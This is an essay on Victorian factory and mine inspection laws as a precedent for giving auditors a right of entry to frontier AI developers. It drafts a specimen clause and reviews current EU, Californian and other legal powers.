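# Victorian mine and factory inspection as a precedent for auditing frontier AI developers

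## The British inspectorates and the AI audit: background

Factory inspection in Britain began in 1833, when Parliament gave four officials the power to enter textile mills without the owner's consent, question anyone at work there and punish breaches of the law on child labour. Mine inspection followed in 1842. Parliament rewrote these powers several times between 1844 and 1860. The first Act came four years before Victoria took the throne, but the inspectors did most of their early work in her reign.

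A law that lets auditors into the companies that train the most capable AI models has to settle who may enter, what they may see and what happens if the company refuses. British lawmakers had to settle the same points for mills and mines. An outsider might want to check how a model behaves before release, how well the company guards it, or whether staff follow the company's own safety rules, but the evidence is on private premises and in private records.

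### Why Parliament created special inspectors

British factory law included a right of entry, a legal power to enter and inspect premises without the owner's consent, well before 1833. The Health and Morals of Apprentices Act of 1802 required the magistrates of each county to appoint two "visitors" a year for the local mills, neither of whom could have an interest in those mills. The visitors could enter at any time and order sanitary improvements, and they had to report in writing.

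The Act's inspection system achieved little. *Origins of the Factory Acts*, by the historian Joanna Innes, describes how magistrates in many counties appointed visitors at first, but appointments then tailed off and the remaining visitors rarely reported. Mill owners were supposed to register with the magistrates, but fewer and fewer did. Sir Robert Peel, the Act's chief promoter, was one of the few who kept registering. A House of Lords committee documented all this in 1819.

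In section 17 of the *Factories Act 1833*, Parliament conceded that the 1802 provisions "were not duly carried into execution" and that people had evaded the law, partly because of a lack of officers "whose special Duty it was to enforce" it. Parliament had an interest in justifying the new office, but Innes's account supports its explanation. The 1802 visitors had at least as free a right to enter as the inspectors who replaced them, and Parliament did not blame their powers of entry. They lacked a salary, a superior who expected reports, and any reason to make enemies of the mill owners in their own county.

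Under the 1833 Act, the Crown appointed the four inspectors and could dismiss them. They had to report to a Secretary of State twice a year and meet at least as often to make their rules and practice consistent. If an inspector applied, the Secretary of State could also appoint salaried assistants, called superintendents at first and sub-inspectors from 1844.

### The Acts in order

| Year | Statute | Workplaces | What Parliament changed |
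|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | 3 & 4 Will. 4 c. 103 | Textile mills | Limited the hours of workers under 18 and created four inspectors |
| 1842 | 5 & 6 Vict. c. 99 | Mines | Barred women, girls and boys under ten from working underground; let the Home Secretary appoint inspectors |
| 1844 | 7 & 8 Vict. c. 15 | Textile mills | Ended the inspectors' powers to try cases and make general rules; strengthened their staff and their right of entry |
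| 1850 | 13 & 14 Vict. c. 54 | Textile mills | Fixed the hours between which women and young persons could work |
| 1850 | 13 & 14 Vict. c. 100 | Coal mines | Created technical inspectors to examine the mines themselves |
| 1855 | 18 & 19 Vict. c. 108 | Coal mines | Set general safety rules for every colliery |
| 1860 | 23 & 24 Vict. c. 151 | Coal and ironstone mines | Raised the minimum age for boys underground to twelve, with an exception for those with proof of schooling; extended the safety rules |

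Writers use "the 1850 Act" for either of two statutes that Parliament passed in the same session. The Factory Act (chapter 54) regulated working hours. Parliament had already capped the working day of women and young persons, but some mill owners ran staggered shifts, known as the relay system, which made it hard to prove how long any one worker had worked. The Act therefore set a fixed working day. The Coal Mines Inspection Act (chapter 100) concerned safety rather than hours. It followed a run of colliery explosions and sent men who understood mining to look for danger.

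In 1833 Parliament barred children under nine from working in most power-driven textile mills, though not silk mills. After a thirty-month phase-in, children under thirteen could work at most nine hours a day and 48 a week, with a longer day allowed in silk mills. Anyone under eighteen could work at most twelve hours a day and 69 a week, and not at night. To enforce these limits, an inspector needed to know a child's age and hours worked, but England then had no civil register of births. Parliament therefore relied on doctors to certify that a child had the "ordinary Strength and Appearance" of a nine-year-old. Inspectors could order mills to keep registers of the children they employed and their hours of attendance.

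Each of these first inspectors could make a regulation that bound the mills in his charge, find a breach of it, and convict the offender himself. The *Factories Act 1844* stopped inspectors from acting as magistrates and took away nearly all of their power to make rules. In exchange, it gave sub-inspectors the same right of entry as their superiors and let inspectors appoint certifying surgeons, doctors with no stake in any factory, to vouch for children's ages. A central office in London kept the records, and every new occupier of a factory had to notify it within one month. Provided that occupiers complied, the inspectors for the first time had a list of the places they were supposed to inspect.

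Mine inspection took longer to establish. Maddison's (2020) law dissertation, *The subject of Government inspection of collieries*, draws largely on parliamentary papers and traces the first official discussion of a mines inspector to a Commons committee of 1835. George Stephenson, the railway engineer, told the committee that an inspector would keep colliery managers "always on the alert", while a colliery proprietor said that government interference was unnecessary. The committee saw advantages in the idea but recorded "many serious objections" and did not pursue it.

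Lord Ashley's bill, which became the *Mines and Collieries Act 1842*, did not provide for inspectors when he introduced it. He thought underground inspection was impossible, and unsafe even if it were possible. The Commons added an inspection clause, but the Lords, where several colliery owners sat, narrowed it so that the inspector would report on the condition of the miners and not of the mine. Maddison treats this small change of wording as decisive, and the later history supports his view. Until Parliament passed a second mines Act in 1850, the duties of Britain's only mines inspector did not include ventilation or roof falls.

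The 1842 Act still allowed boys of ten to work underground. Short summaries often overstate what it did for children. History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Inspectorates*, for example, says it prohibited "women and children" from underground work.

The Coal Mines Inspection Act became law on 14 August 1850. *British Mark a Century of Progress in Coal Mine Health and Safety* (Swaminathan, 1950) treats that date as the end of two centuries of uncontrolled mining. This overstates the change, because the new inspectors could examine a mine and point out its defects but had no code of safety rules to judge it by. Parliament supplied one in 1855. *General Rules of the Colliery from the Mines Inspectors Report 1855*, published by the Northern Mine Research Society, reproduces the version for Lancashire, Cheshire and North Wales. The first rule requires enough ventilation to "dilute and render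 harmless noxious gases" under ordinary circumstances, and a later one requires secure fencing around disused shafts. How much ventilation was adequate remained a matter of judgement.

Parliament left the 1842 Act in force when it passed the 1850 Act, so two kinds of mines inspector worked side by side. The inspector under the 1842 Act looked into the lives of the mining population and the employment of women and boys, while those under the 1850 Act inspected the pits.

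### Three inspectors

Leonard Horner, a Scottish geologist and educational reformer, was one of the original four factory inspectors and served until 1859. Cawood (2020), in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration*, credits Horner and the Factory Office with helping to reform British public administration from within.

Hugh Seymour Tremenheere, a barrister who had inspected schools since 1839, became the first mines inspector in December 1843. According to Maddison, he never went down a shaft, and in 1847 he urged the government to create a separate office for the safety of the mines themselves.

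Matthias Dunn, one of the first four inspectors under the 1850 mines Act, had managed collieries and published work on mine safety before he took charge of inspections in Northumberland, Durham, Cumberland and Scotland.

### What an AI audit is

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts models as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best. Training such a model takes a great deal of compute, the hardware and processing time used to train and run AI models, most of it in large data centres. Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which are stored in one or more files. Anyone who copies these files has the model, whereas no mill owner had an asset that a visitor could take whole in this way.

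An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it will help someone plan a cyberattack. How much it can establish depends partly on the tester's access to the model. With "black-box" access, the tester sends the model questions and reads its answers, as any customer could. With "white-box" access, the tester can also examine the model's weights and internal workings.

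A frontier AI audit is an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices that uses non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want it to cover training records, compute logs, board minutes and interviews with staff, as well as the model itself. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit supports. At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, the auditor takes much of what the company provides on trust. At AAL-4, the auditor should be able to rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

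Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access to their records, which contain trade secrets and security details that could help a thief or an attacker. Outsiders reply that a company should not assess itself, and that under today's individually negotiated contracts the developer can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the public can read.

Those contracts are the largest difference between an AI audit, as its advocates usually describe it, and a Victorian inspection. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do the work because they think this would spread authority more widely and make politically motivated investigations less likely, and because private firms can pay the salaries that specialists command. But a private auditor has no right of entry unless a legislature grants one. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, finds that safety auditors in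 other industries often struggle to get the evidence they need because they depend on the people they audit to cooperate, and he expects AI auditors to have the same problem. The 1802 visitors were in roughly the opposite position, since they had a full legal right to enter but no professional reason to use it.

### Where AI researchers have looked for precedents

Writers on AI governance have mentioned the 1833 inspectorate in passing, but the more detailed comparisons are with other industries. Mökander traces safety auditing to industrial Britain in a single paragraph that credits trade unions and omits the inspectors.

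Proposals for inspecting data centres tend to start from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not diverting civil nuclear material to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the agency as a frequently cited reference point and rates physical inspection of AI sites as deployable now, though labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would confine inspectors to the largest computing clusters, perhaps to randomly chosen chips or racks, to protect trade secrets. It also notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency was founded. The nuclear precedent suits a treaty in which states consent to mutual inspection, but it is less useful to a national legislature that wants to send its own officials into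 private companies, as Parliament did in 1833.

A second group of writers looks to bank supervision, in which officials watch a firm continuously and have wide discretion over what to ask for. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* finds finance a more useful comparison than nuclear power, even though nuclear power more obviously resembles catastrophic AI risk. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for supervising companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic this way, but only because it considers every other form of regulation inadequate, since giving officials so much discretion carries its own risks. Parliament's decision in 1844 to stop inspectors from judging their own cases is an early example of a legislature reducing that kind of risk while keeping the inspectors.

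The closest work to a Victorian comparison is *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note that compares California's vetoed AI safety bill, SB 1047, with older regulation of dangerous technology. Its steamboat chapter resembles the story of the 1802 visitors, since both legislatures gave inspection to local judicial officers, were disappointed, and moved to a national body. In 1838 Congress had district judges appoint boiler inspectors. The judges knew little about boilers, most people who knew more had money in the business, and standards varied by region. Congress tightened the technical rules in 1852 and created a central inspection service in 1871.

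The same note contains a warning about taking lessons from Victorian Britain. In 1865 Parliament required a person on foot with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, a rule written for heavy steam engines that still applied when light motor cars arrived. People wary of regulation can cite that Act as readily as others cite the factory inspectors. But the red flag rule prescribed how to operate a machine, so it became outdated as the machine changed. An inspector's power to enter, ask questions and read records becomes outdated more slowly because it does not depend on a particular machine.

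No established literature compares the inspectors' powers, clause by clause, with those an AI auditor would need. The comparison therefore has to rely on the statutes and the record of their use, and it is more likely to contain errors than one that critics have already examined.

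## Drafting a right of entry that works

Parliament wrote a right of entry to mills or mines in 1833, 1842, 1844, 1850 and 1887, and worded it differently each time. Some of the differences determined whether an inspector could do anything useful once he arrived. Under the 1833 Act, an inspector's assistant could enter a mill but not the rooms where the children worked. Until its third reading in the House of Lords, the 1842 mines bill allowed an inspector to enter any pit in the country but made no provision for getting him to the bottom.

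### The clauses compared

In the factory Acts of 1833 and 1844 and the mines Act of 1842, Parliament put most of the inspectors' power into one or two very long sentences. Boyd's history *Coal Mines Inspection* (1879) summarises the mines Act of 1850. By the *Coal Mines Regulation Act 1887*, Parliament was using a numbered list, and the *Mines and Quarries Act 1954* extended the list to cover samples, tests and a wider range of documents.

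| Act | Who could enter | Where | When | With whom | What the owner had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Factories Act 1833*, ss. 17–19 | Inspectors and superintendents | Inspectors: any mill and its school. Superintendents: only parts not used for manufacturing | Inspectors: day or night, while the mill was at work | Anyone the inspector chose | Keep registers, open them to the inspector, send him information on request |
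| *Mines and Collieries Act 1842*, s. 3 | Any "proper Person" the Home Secretary appointed | Any mine, with its works, buildings and machinery | Any time, day or night | No one mentioned | Furnish the means to visit and inspect |
| *Factories Act 1844*, s. 3 | Inspectors and sub-inspectors | Every part of any factory, and schools for factory children | Day or night, while anyone was employed there | The certifying surgeon and a constable | Admit the inspector without delay, produce the registers, let him question people alone |
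| Mines Act of 1850, from Boyd's summary | Inspectors of coal mines | Any colliery, above and below ground | Any time | No one mentioned | Keep accurate plans and produce them |
| *Coal Mines Regulation Act 1887*, s. 41 | Inspectors | Every part of any mine | "Reasonable times" by day and night, without impeding the work | No one mentioned | Furnish the means for any entry, inspection or inquiry |
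| *Mines and Quarries Act 1954*, s. 145 | Inspectors | Any mine, quarry or rescue station | Any time, day or night | A constable if the inspector expected serious obstruction; a vet for inquiries about animals | Give "facilities and assistance", produce relevant documents |

Both factory Acts tied entry to working hours, which suited laws that mostly regulated those hours. In 1844 Parliament also let inspectors enter by day any place they had "Reason to believe to be a Factory", so an owner could not keep them out simply by denying that his building was one.

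The 1833 Act oddly gave its two ranks of official different rights of entry. An inspector could go anywhere in a working mill and question anyone there on oath. A superintendent could enter the schoolroom, the counting-house (the mill's office) and any other part except those "used for manufacturing Processes". A superintendent could therefore read in the register that a boy had gone home at a certain hour, but could not check whether the boy was still at his machine. Parliament gave no reason in the Act for this exception, but a likely one is that owners feared for their trade secrets.

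Whatever the reason for it, the split between inspectors' and superintendents' powers made superintendents much less useful to Parliament. Four inspectors had to cover the whole United Kingdom, and a superintendent visiting alone could only compare one document with another. Parliament ended the split in 1844. An AI auditor who may read a developer's safety documents but may not test the model is in roughly the same position as a superintendent before 1844.

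### The Lords debate of 1 August 1842

In July 1842 the northern coal owners tried to remove the clause on mine inspectors from Lord Ashley's bill. Ashley had already tried to reassure them. Hansard's *Mines and Collieries*, the record of the Lords' second-reading debate, includes his letter of 8 July to the owners' agent, John Buddle. Ashley wrote that he had "said nothing about" underground inspectors, and that the jurisdiction of any officials the government sent would "not extend to the discipline of the mines". The Earl of Devon, who took the bill through the Lords, defended the clause by arguing that the government could not get evidence from a mine in the ordinary way.

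The owners were not reassured. On 23 July their committee met in Newcastle and asked the Marquess of Londonderry, one of the largest owners, to press for "the entire omission of the clause". The committee argued that parents worked alongside their children and that the magistrates already had enough power to protect both. According to Hansard, Londonderry read the resolution to the House two days later. He had few allies there, and by Boyd's account the Lords sent the bill forward by 49 votes to 3.

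At the third reading on 1 August, Londonderry changed his approach and called the clause "absolutely inoperative", according to Hansard. It allowed an inspector to come to a colliery, but no owner had to lower him down the shaft or keep the colliery working during his visit. If the bill passed as it stood, Londonderry would give no help and would tell any inspector, "You may go down the pit how you can ..." He spent much of the rest of his speech complaining that the official report on child labour in the mines had given 21 pages to Durham and Northumberland, but 96½ pages and all its woodcuts to the bad districts.

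Lord Redesdale, who had moved the third reading, was inclined to leave the clause alone. He did not think Londonderry would "brave the inference" people would draw if he obstructed an inspector. Lord Campbell, a lawyer, took the threat more seriously. He agreed with Londonderry's reading of the clause and noted that Londonderry had warned that he intended to resist. He therefore suggested requiring owners or their agents to furnish, "at all reasonable times", the means an inspector needed.

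Londonderry then asked for compensation, because inspections would often stop work at a colliery. He also wanted credit for his generosity in telling the House that the right of inspection was worthless, when he could have told the mine owners of the north and of Scotland instead.

Lord Wharncliffe, the Lord President of the Council and a coal owner, moved the amendment on the spot. It said that owners, occupiers and their agents were "hereby required to furnish the means necessary" for an inspector to visit and inspect. He left out Campbell's words about reasonable times and offered no compensation. The Lords agreed to the amendment and passed the bill at the same sitting, and the wording went into section 3 of the Act.

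A bare right of entry obliges a mine owner to stand aside, but that doesn't get an inspector down the shaft when the owner controls the rope, the winding engine and the man who works it. Wharncliffe's amendment required the owner to provide a way down. This closed only one of the two gaps that Londonderry had described, because the owner could still stop work for the day and show the inspector an idle pit.

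The new duty also had no obvious penalty behind it, because section 5 set fines per person unlawfully employed. By 1887 Parliament had made it a separate offence to refuse an inspector the means of entry. It is hard to judge how well the duty worked in its first years because, by Boyd's account, the government told its first mines inspector not to go underground. The debate is good evidence that the gap existed but weaker evidence that the amendment filled it.

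### What the inspector could inquire into

Section 3 of the 1842 Act let the inspector examine the whole mine, including its machinery, but restricted his inquiries to matters "within the Provisions of this Act". Those provisions dealt mainly with who could work underground, the terms of apprenticeship and the payment of wages in public houses. His report was to cover "the State and Condition of the Persons working in such Mine" and whether the owner was obeying the Act, but not the state of the mine itself.

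Under section 45 of the *Factories Act 1833*, factory inspectors reported on the condition of the factories as well as of the children. Parliament gave the mines inspector a narrower remit in 1842. Maddison blames the Lords for the limit, but according to Hansard, Londonderry told the Lords on 25 July that the inspectors' clause was the only one that stood unchanged. Boyd records that when the bill came back to the Commons, Ashley complained that the Lords had left it "invalidated in principle, and made inoperative". The limit on inspection, though, matched Ashley's own assurance to Buddle that the officials would keep out of the discipline of the mines.

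Parliament widened inspectors' powers of inquiry in stages. The 1850 Act covered everything relating to the miners' safety. The 1887 Act named ventilation, the condition of the mine and "the sufficiency of the special rules", meaning the safety rules particular to that mine. An inspector could therefore ask whether a colliery's own rules were good enough, as well as whether the men followed them. The 1954 Act let inspectors look into any matter that appeared to them to affect safety or health.

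The word "sufficiency" would be worth copying into an AI statute. Frontier AI developers publish their own safety policies, and a legislature might authorize inspectors only to check compliance with them. An inspector with that mandate could have full access to the building, find that the policy overlooked a serious danger, and have no breach to report.

### Reasonable times

The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* let inspectors onto railways "at all reasonable Times" and required them to produce their authority on request. Parliament did not use this narrower wording for mines in 1842, but in 1887 it limited entry to reasonable times and added that the inspector must not "impede or obstruct the working of the mine". A mines bill before the Commons in December 1911 repeated both limits (Hansard, 1911). By 1954 they had been removed, and an inspector could again enter "at any time".

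Londonderry had wanted compensation for lost output. In 1887 owners instead got a rule that inspectors must not cause the loss. This could conflict with the owner's duty to furnish the means for an inspection, since a cage could not carry coal while it was carrying an inspector. The section did not rank the two duties, so an owner could cite the rule to delay a visit. An AI developer in the middle of a costly training run could make the same argument, with a better case than most colliery owners had. The drafter's task is to limit disruption without letting the developer decide when the inspector may start.

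### A specimen clause for a frontier AI developer

Londonderry's objection applies with even more force to a data centre. A visitor can walk the whole building and see little but racks, cables and cooling equipment, because the weights, logs and test results sit behind logins. A specimen clause could begin with the place and the hour:

> (1) An inspector may at any time enter any office, laboratory or data centre that a frontier AI developer uses to build, store, test or run its models, whoever owns the premises. An inspector may enter by day any place that he or she has reason to believe is one of these.

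Tying the right of entry to working hours, as the factory Acts did, would be a mistake here, because a training run continues overnight with hardly anyone in the building and stored weights need protection whether or not anybody is using them. The draft's second sentence adapts the 1844 power over suspected factories and would cover a computing cluster that the developer had not declared.

> (2) The inspector may examine any matter that appears to him or her to affect the safety or security of the developer's models, including whether the developer's own rules are sufficient. The inspector may bring specialists, and may question in private anyone who has worked for the developer in the past two years.

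This combines the 1887 and 1954 wording on subject matter with the 1844 power to question people alone. Both the 1844 and 1954 Acts applied to workers who had left within the previous two months. Two years is more suitable for AI, since the person who built a safety test may have changed jobs before the model it covers goes on sale. In 1954 Parliament also let the worker nominate someone to be present and barred the use of his answers as evidence against him. A legislature that wants frank answers from engineers should consider at least the second protection.

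> (3) Anyone who supplies compute to the developer must give the inspector the facilities and assistance within the supplier's control. The inspector may not examine the data of the supplier's other customers.

Developers rent much of their computing capacity from cloud companies, so the firm that trains a model may be unable to give an inspector access to the machines the model runs on. Coal mining had a similar arrangement. In some districts, Boyd explains, owners left the pits to contractors called butties, who delivered coal at an agreed price per ton and ran all the work. The 1842 duty fell on owners, occupiers and their agents, so it was open to argument whether a butty was covered. The 1954 Act avoided this problem by placing the duty on "any person having responsibilities in relation to a mine", as far as those responsibilities went. Subsection (3) does the same for cloud companies.

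Computing capacity in another country is harder to inspect because the right of entry stops at the border. The duty to furnish the means of inspection can still bind a developer with a domestic office, and the inspector can then examine the foreign machines remotely from that office.

> (4) The developer must furnish the means necessary to inspect, including:
> (a) credentials for the systems the inspector names, at the level of access the inspector specifies;
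> (b) staff who can operate and explain those systems;
> (c) enough compute to run the inspector's tests on the model versions the inspector chooses, and to repeat any test on which the developer relies;
> (d) a secure, suitably equipped room for examining material that must not leave the premises.

An AI inspector needs credentials as a mine inspector in 1842 needed the rope, but credentials come in more varieties. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of access that an outside evaluator might need, including access to the model's answers, its internal workings, its training and evaluation data, and the hardware. It also describes a "grey-box" level between black-box and white-box access, at which the tester might see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or train it further on new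 examples. Developers and evaluators have no agreed definition of adequate access, and the European Union's code of practice promises evaluators "sufficient access" without defining it. A clause that granted only "access" would let the developer choose the level, so paragraph (a) gives that choice to the inspector.

Paragraph (b) is the easiest to overlook. A large developer's internal systems are unfamiliar to outsiders, so an inspector with a valid login could spend days looking for the right log. The 1954 wording, "facilities and assistance", covers help with such a search.

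A developer's best claim to the compensation that Londonderry asked for would be for compute. Lowering a man down a shaft cost an owner little, whereas a large round of tests occupies machines that the developer could otherwise use or sell. A legislature could set a free allowance, perhaps as a share of the compute that trained the model, and pay for anything beyond it. Without a set figure, the two sides would have to negotiate one at each inspection. The inspector's choice of version also matters because a test of the public product does not show what the model could do without its safeguards, which someone who stole the weights might be able to remove. The words about repeating tests address Londonderry's second gap, the idle pit, by requiring the developer to run the process while the inspector watches.

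> (5) If two methods would answer the inspector's question equally well, the inspector must use the one that disturbs the developer's work less. The developer may not delay the inspection because of a disagreement about timing, method or secrecy.

> (6) The inspector may copy records and test results, but not weights. Credentials issued under this section expire when the inspection ends.

Subsection (5) keeps the fair part of the 1887 limits and removes the opportunity for delay. Subsection (6) departs from Victorian practice. Factory inspectors could copy any register they wanted, but a set of model weights is worth more to a thief than any mill register was.

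### Trade secrets and security

Developers have a real case for keeping outsiders away from their most sensitive systems, and Hurel and colleagues set out much of it. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops in late 2025 with AI developers, evaluators and security specialists. They rated each kind of access for the danger of theft, tampering, accidental exposure and other harms, and judged the power to alter a model's internals the most dangerous. The power to read those internals carries a high risk of theft, because anyone who can read all the weights may be able to copy them. Even black-box access carries some risk, since a rival can train an imitation on a model's answers.

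Hurel and colleagues give several real cases, though few arose from an evaluation. The closest to one came in February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens from Salesloft, a trusted outside supplier, and used them to extract large volumes of data from its clients' Salesforce accounts. An inspectorate holding credentials for every leading developer would be an attractive target for similar theft.

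The Meta case is a stronger argument against sending copies to outsiders than against letting outsiders in. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators examine weights inside systems that block any export, or in secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a computer that protect data while it is in use. To guard against stolen logins, they propose hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, and the least access the work requires. They would also screen evaluators and check their employers' security before letting them in. These controls would let evaluators examine the weights while restricting what they can take away, whereas Parliament in 1833 kept superintendents from seeing the manufacturing process by barring them from the rooms, possibly to protect trade secrets.

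An inspector who has learned how one company trains its models could later take those commercial secrets to a job at another. The RUSI paper suggests non-compete clauses and a ban on gathering data that would help to imitate a model. For moves in the other direction, the *Railway Regulation Act 1840* barred anyone from becoming a railway inspector within a year of having been a director. An AI statute would need a waiting period in both directions.

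Google supported the RUSI project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops, so the project's conclusion against blanket restrictions on access carries some weight. Its risk ratings are less solid because they rest on expert judgement and public reports, and the project itself describes them as indicative.

The larger difficulty is that Hurel and colleagues were writing about evaluators who work under contract, and expressly left out government regulators. Some of their controls would weaken a statutory inspection if a legislature copied them unchanged. For example, the developer approves access on a need-to-know basis and reviews the pattern of an evaluator's queries. This is ordinary caution between contracting parties, but it would let a company decide what an inspector needed to know and watch which questions he or she asked. The inspectorate should approve its inspectors'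 access itself, hold the logs of their sessions, and release those logs to the developer only if there is evidence of a leak.

Some owners thought inspection superfluous. At the third reading of the 1850 mines bill in the Commons, a Mr Forster, who was connected with a colliery employing 1,500 men and boys, said that it "must be a dead letter" in large collieries like his. According to Hansard, he argued that such collieries already had their own inspectors, as competent as any the government could find, and that his colliery had lost no more than about one man a year over fifteen years. Frontier developers can make a similar argument, since their internal teams know the models better than any visitor could. Hurel and colleagues accept that internal testers see more, but argue that the pace and commercial pressure of the work can leave them with blind spots. Forster may have been right about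 his own pits, but nobody outside the company could check his figures without a right of entry.

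## Legal powers over AI developers today

Of the European Union, the United States and Britain, only the EU has an AI law that lets officials enter a frontier developer's offices. That right applies to products the developer builds on its models. For the models themselves, EU officials have deeper technical access but no right of entry. California and New York require developers to publish information and submit reports, and Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor from 2028. The White House and the British government rely on agreements with developers.

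### What the EU can demand of a model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes a model from a product built on it. The model behind ChatGPT is a "general-purpose AI model", while the ChatGPT app is an "AI system". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises both when one company makes both, but under different articles.

Companies with the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which roughly means the danger of large-scale harm across the EU. That duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

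Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a developer to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its purpose and set a deadline. The company replies through its representatives or lawyers. Article 91 does not let the Commission question a particular engineer, whereas a factory inspector in 1844 could take a mill worker aside and ask how long she had been at her machine.

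*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model if it cannot judge compliance from the documents, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is the connection through which other software sends queries to a model.) Here too the request must give reasons and a deadline, so the developer has advance notice.

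The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, settles most potential disputes over what "appropriate technical means" requires in the officials' favour. They may demand the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. They may also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which in effect lets them claim some of the developer's compute.

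The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of what the officials do, so that the company cannot see which questions they ask.

This list of access rights is open to legal challenge because the Commission wrote it in its own secondary rules, whereas Wharncliffe's amendment of 1842 went into the Act of Parliament itself. Article 92 mentions source code but not weights, so a developer could ask the EU's Court of Justice to rule that the Commission had exceeded its mandate. The Commission would probably win, because "further appropriate technical means" is broad, but the case could take far longer than the evaluation.

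After an evaluation, the European Commission can use Article 93 of the EU AI Act to ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

In guidance on the August 2026 change, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It had been holding such dialogues since 2025, and most of the developers concerned have signed the EU's code of practice. Dialogue is quicker than a formal request and probably produces better explanations, since engineers can take part, but the developer decides what to disclose in it. The formal powers may make the developer more candid even if the Commission never uses them, if the developer believes it would.

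The missing right of entry matters less for testing a model than for investigating how its developer behaved. An official with the weights and enough compute can learn more about whether a model can help with a cyberattack by testing it in Brussels than by touring a data centre. But evidence of whether staff skipped a safety test or left the weights poorly guarded is in internal messages, door records and people's memories, and the Commission has to know that a record exists before it can ask for it.

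### The EU's right of entry

Article 14 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020*, the European Union's law on policing regulated goods, requires every member state to give its authorities the power to make unannounced inspections and enter any premises that a company uses for its business. Authorities must also be able to buy samples under a false identity and take them apart. A member state may require its officials to apply to a court before using these powers.

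In July 2026 the EU spelled out a version of these powers for the AI Office. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly simplifies or postpones parts of the AI Act, but it also inserted Article 75a, which allows officials to enter a company's premises, examine and copy its records, ask staff for explanations and record the answers. They may seal rooms and records during the inspection. They can also order the company to give access to its AI systems and explain them, which comes close to the old duty to furnish the means of inspection. If the company resists, the national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The AI Office must obtain a judge's permission where national law requires it.

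A factory inspector of 1844 had much the same powers, apart from the seals, but the AI Office may use them for different purposes. Under *Article 75*, in the Commission's current text, the Office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. This appears to include ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Exceptions include AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws.

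But Article 75a allows inspections only for "the tasks assigned to it under this Section", and the articles on models are in a different section. Officials could therefore enter OpenAI's Dublin office to check whether ChatGPT breaks a rule for AI systems but, as the article is worded, not to check whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risk of its model helping someone make a weapon.

Inspectors also have few rules on AI systems to enforce yet. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then an inspector would mostly check that AI-generated content is marked and that developers avoid banned practices, such as offering a system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. The 1842 mines Act similarly combined a wide right of entry with a narrow remit.

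Officials have a partial way round this limit. If they visited a company about the marking of images and found evidence of a neglected systemic risk, they could arguably act on it, because they may use what they collect "only for the purpose of this Regulation" and the duties on models belong to the same regulation. They could not use the marking as a pretext, because they must tell the company the subject and purpose of the visit.

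The right of entry is also limited by where premises are and whose they are. It covers premises "located in the Union", but the leading American developers keep most of their researchers in the United States. Article 75a also refers to premises "of the operator concerned", whereas the 2019 regulation covers premises that a company "uses". A developer could therefore argue that a data centre where it only rents machines belongs to someone else and is not covered. A recital to the Omnibus strengthens that argument because it bars the AI Office from using a general power to get around the limits of a more specific one.

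An AI company could try to delay an unannounced inspection by claiming a right to be heard first. Article 75a builds on the 2019 power to make unannounced inspections, and it requires the AI Office to warn the national authority beforehand but not the company. However, the Omnibus also gives AI companies the right in the 2019 regulation to be heard before an authority takes a "measure, decision or order". Except in urgent cases, they must be given at least ten working days for this. If the AI Office orders an inspection by formal decision, the company's lawyers could claim those ten days. A court would probably reject this argument, since otherwise the word "unannounced" would mean very little, but the Omnibus does not expressly rule it out.

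### The American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, and a report when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

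Under SB 53, a developer may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must keep the full text for five years. Unlike the 1833 Factory Act, which let inspectors read mill registers, SB 53 gives no inspector a right to enter a developer's premises or read the unredacted text. To see that text, California's Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers, such as a subpoena. SB 53 does protect employees who report serious dangers, so information can still get outside the company through them.

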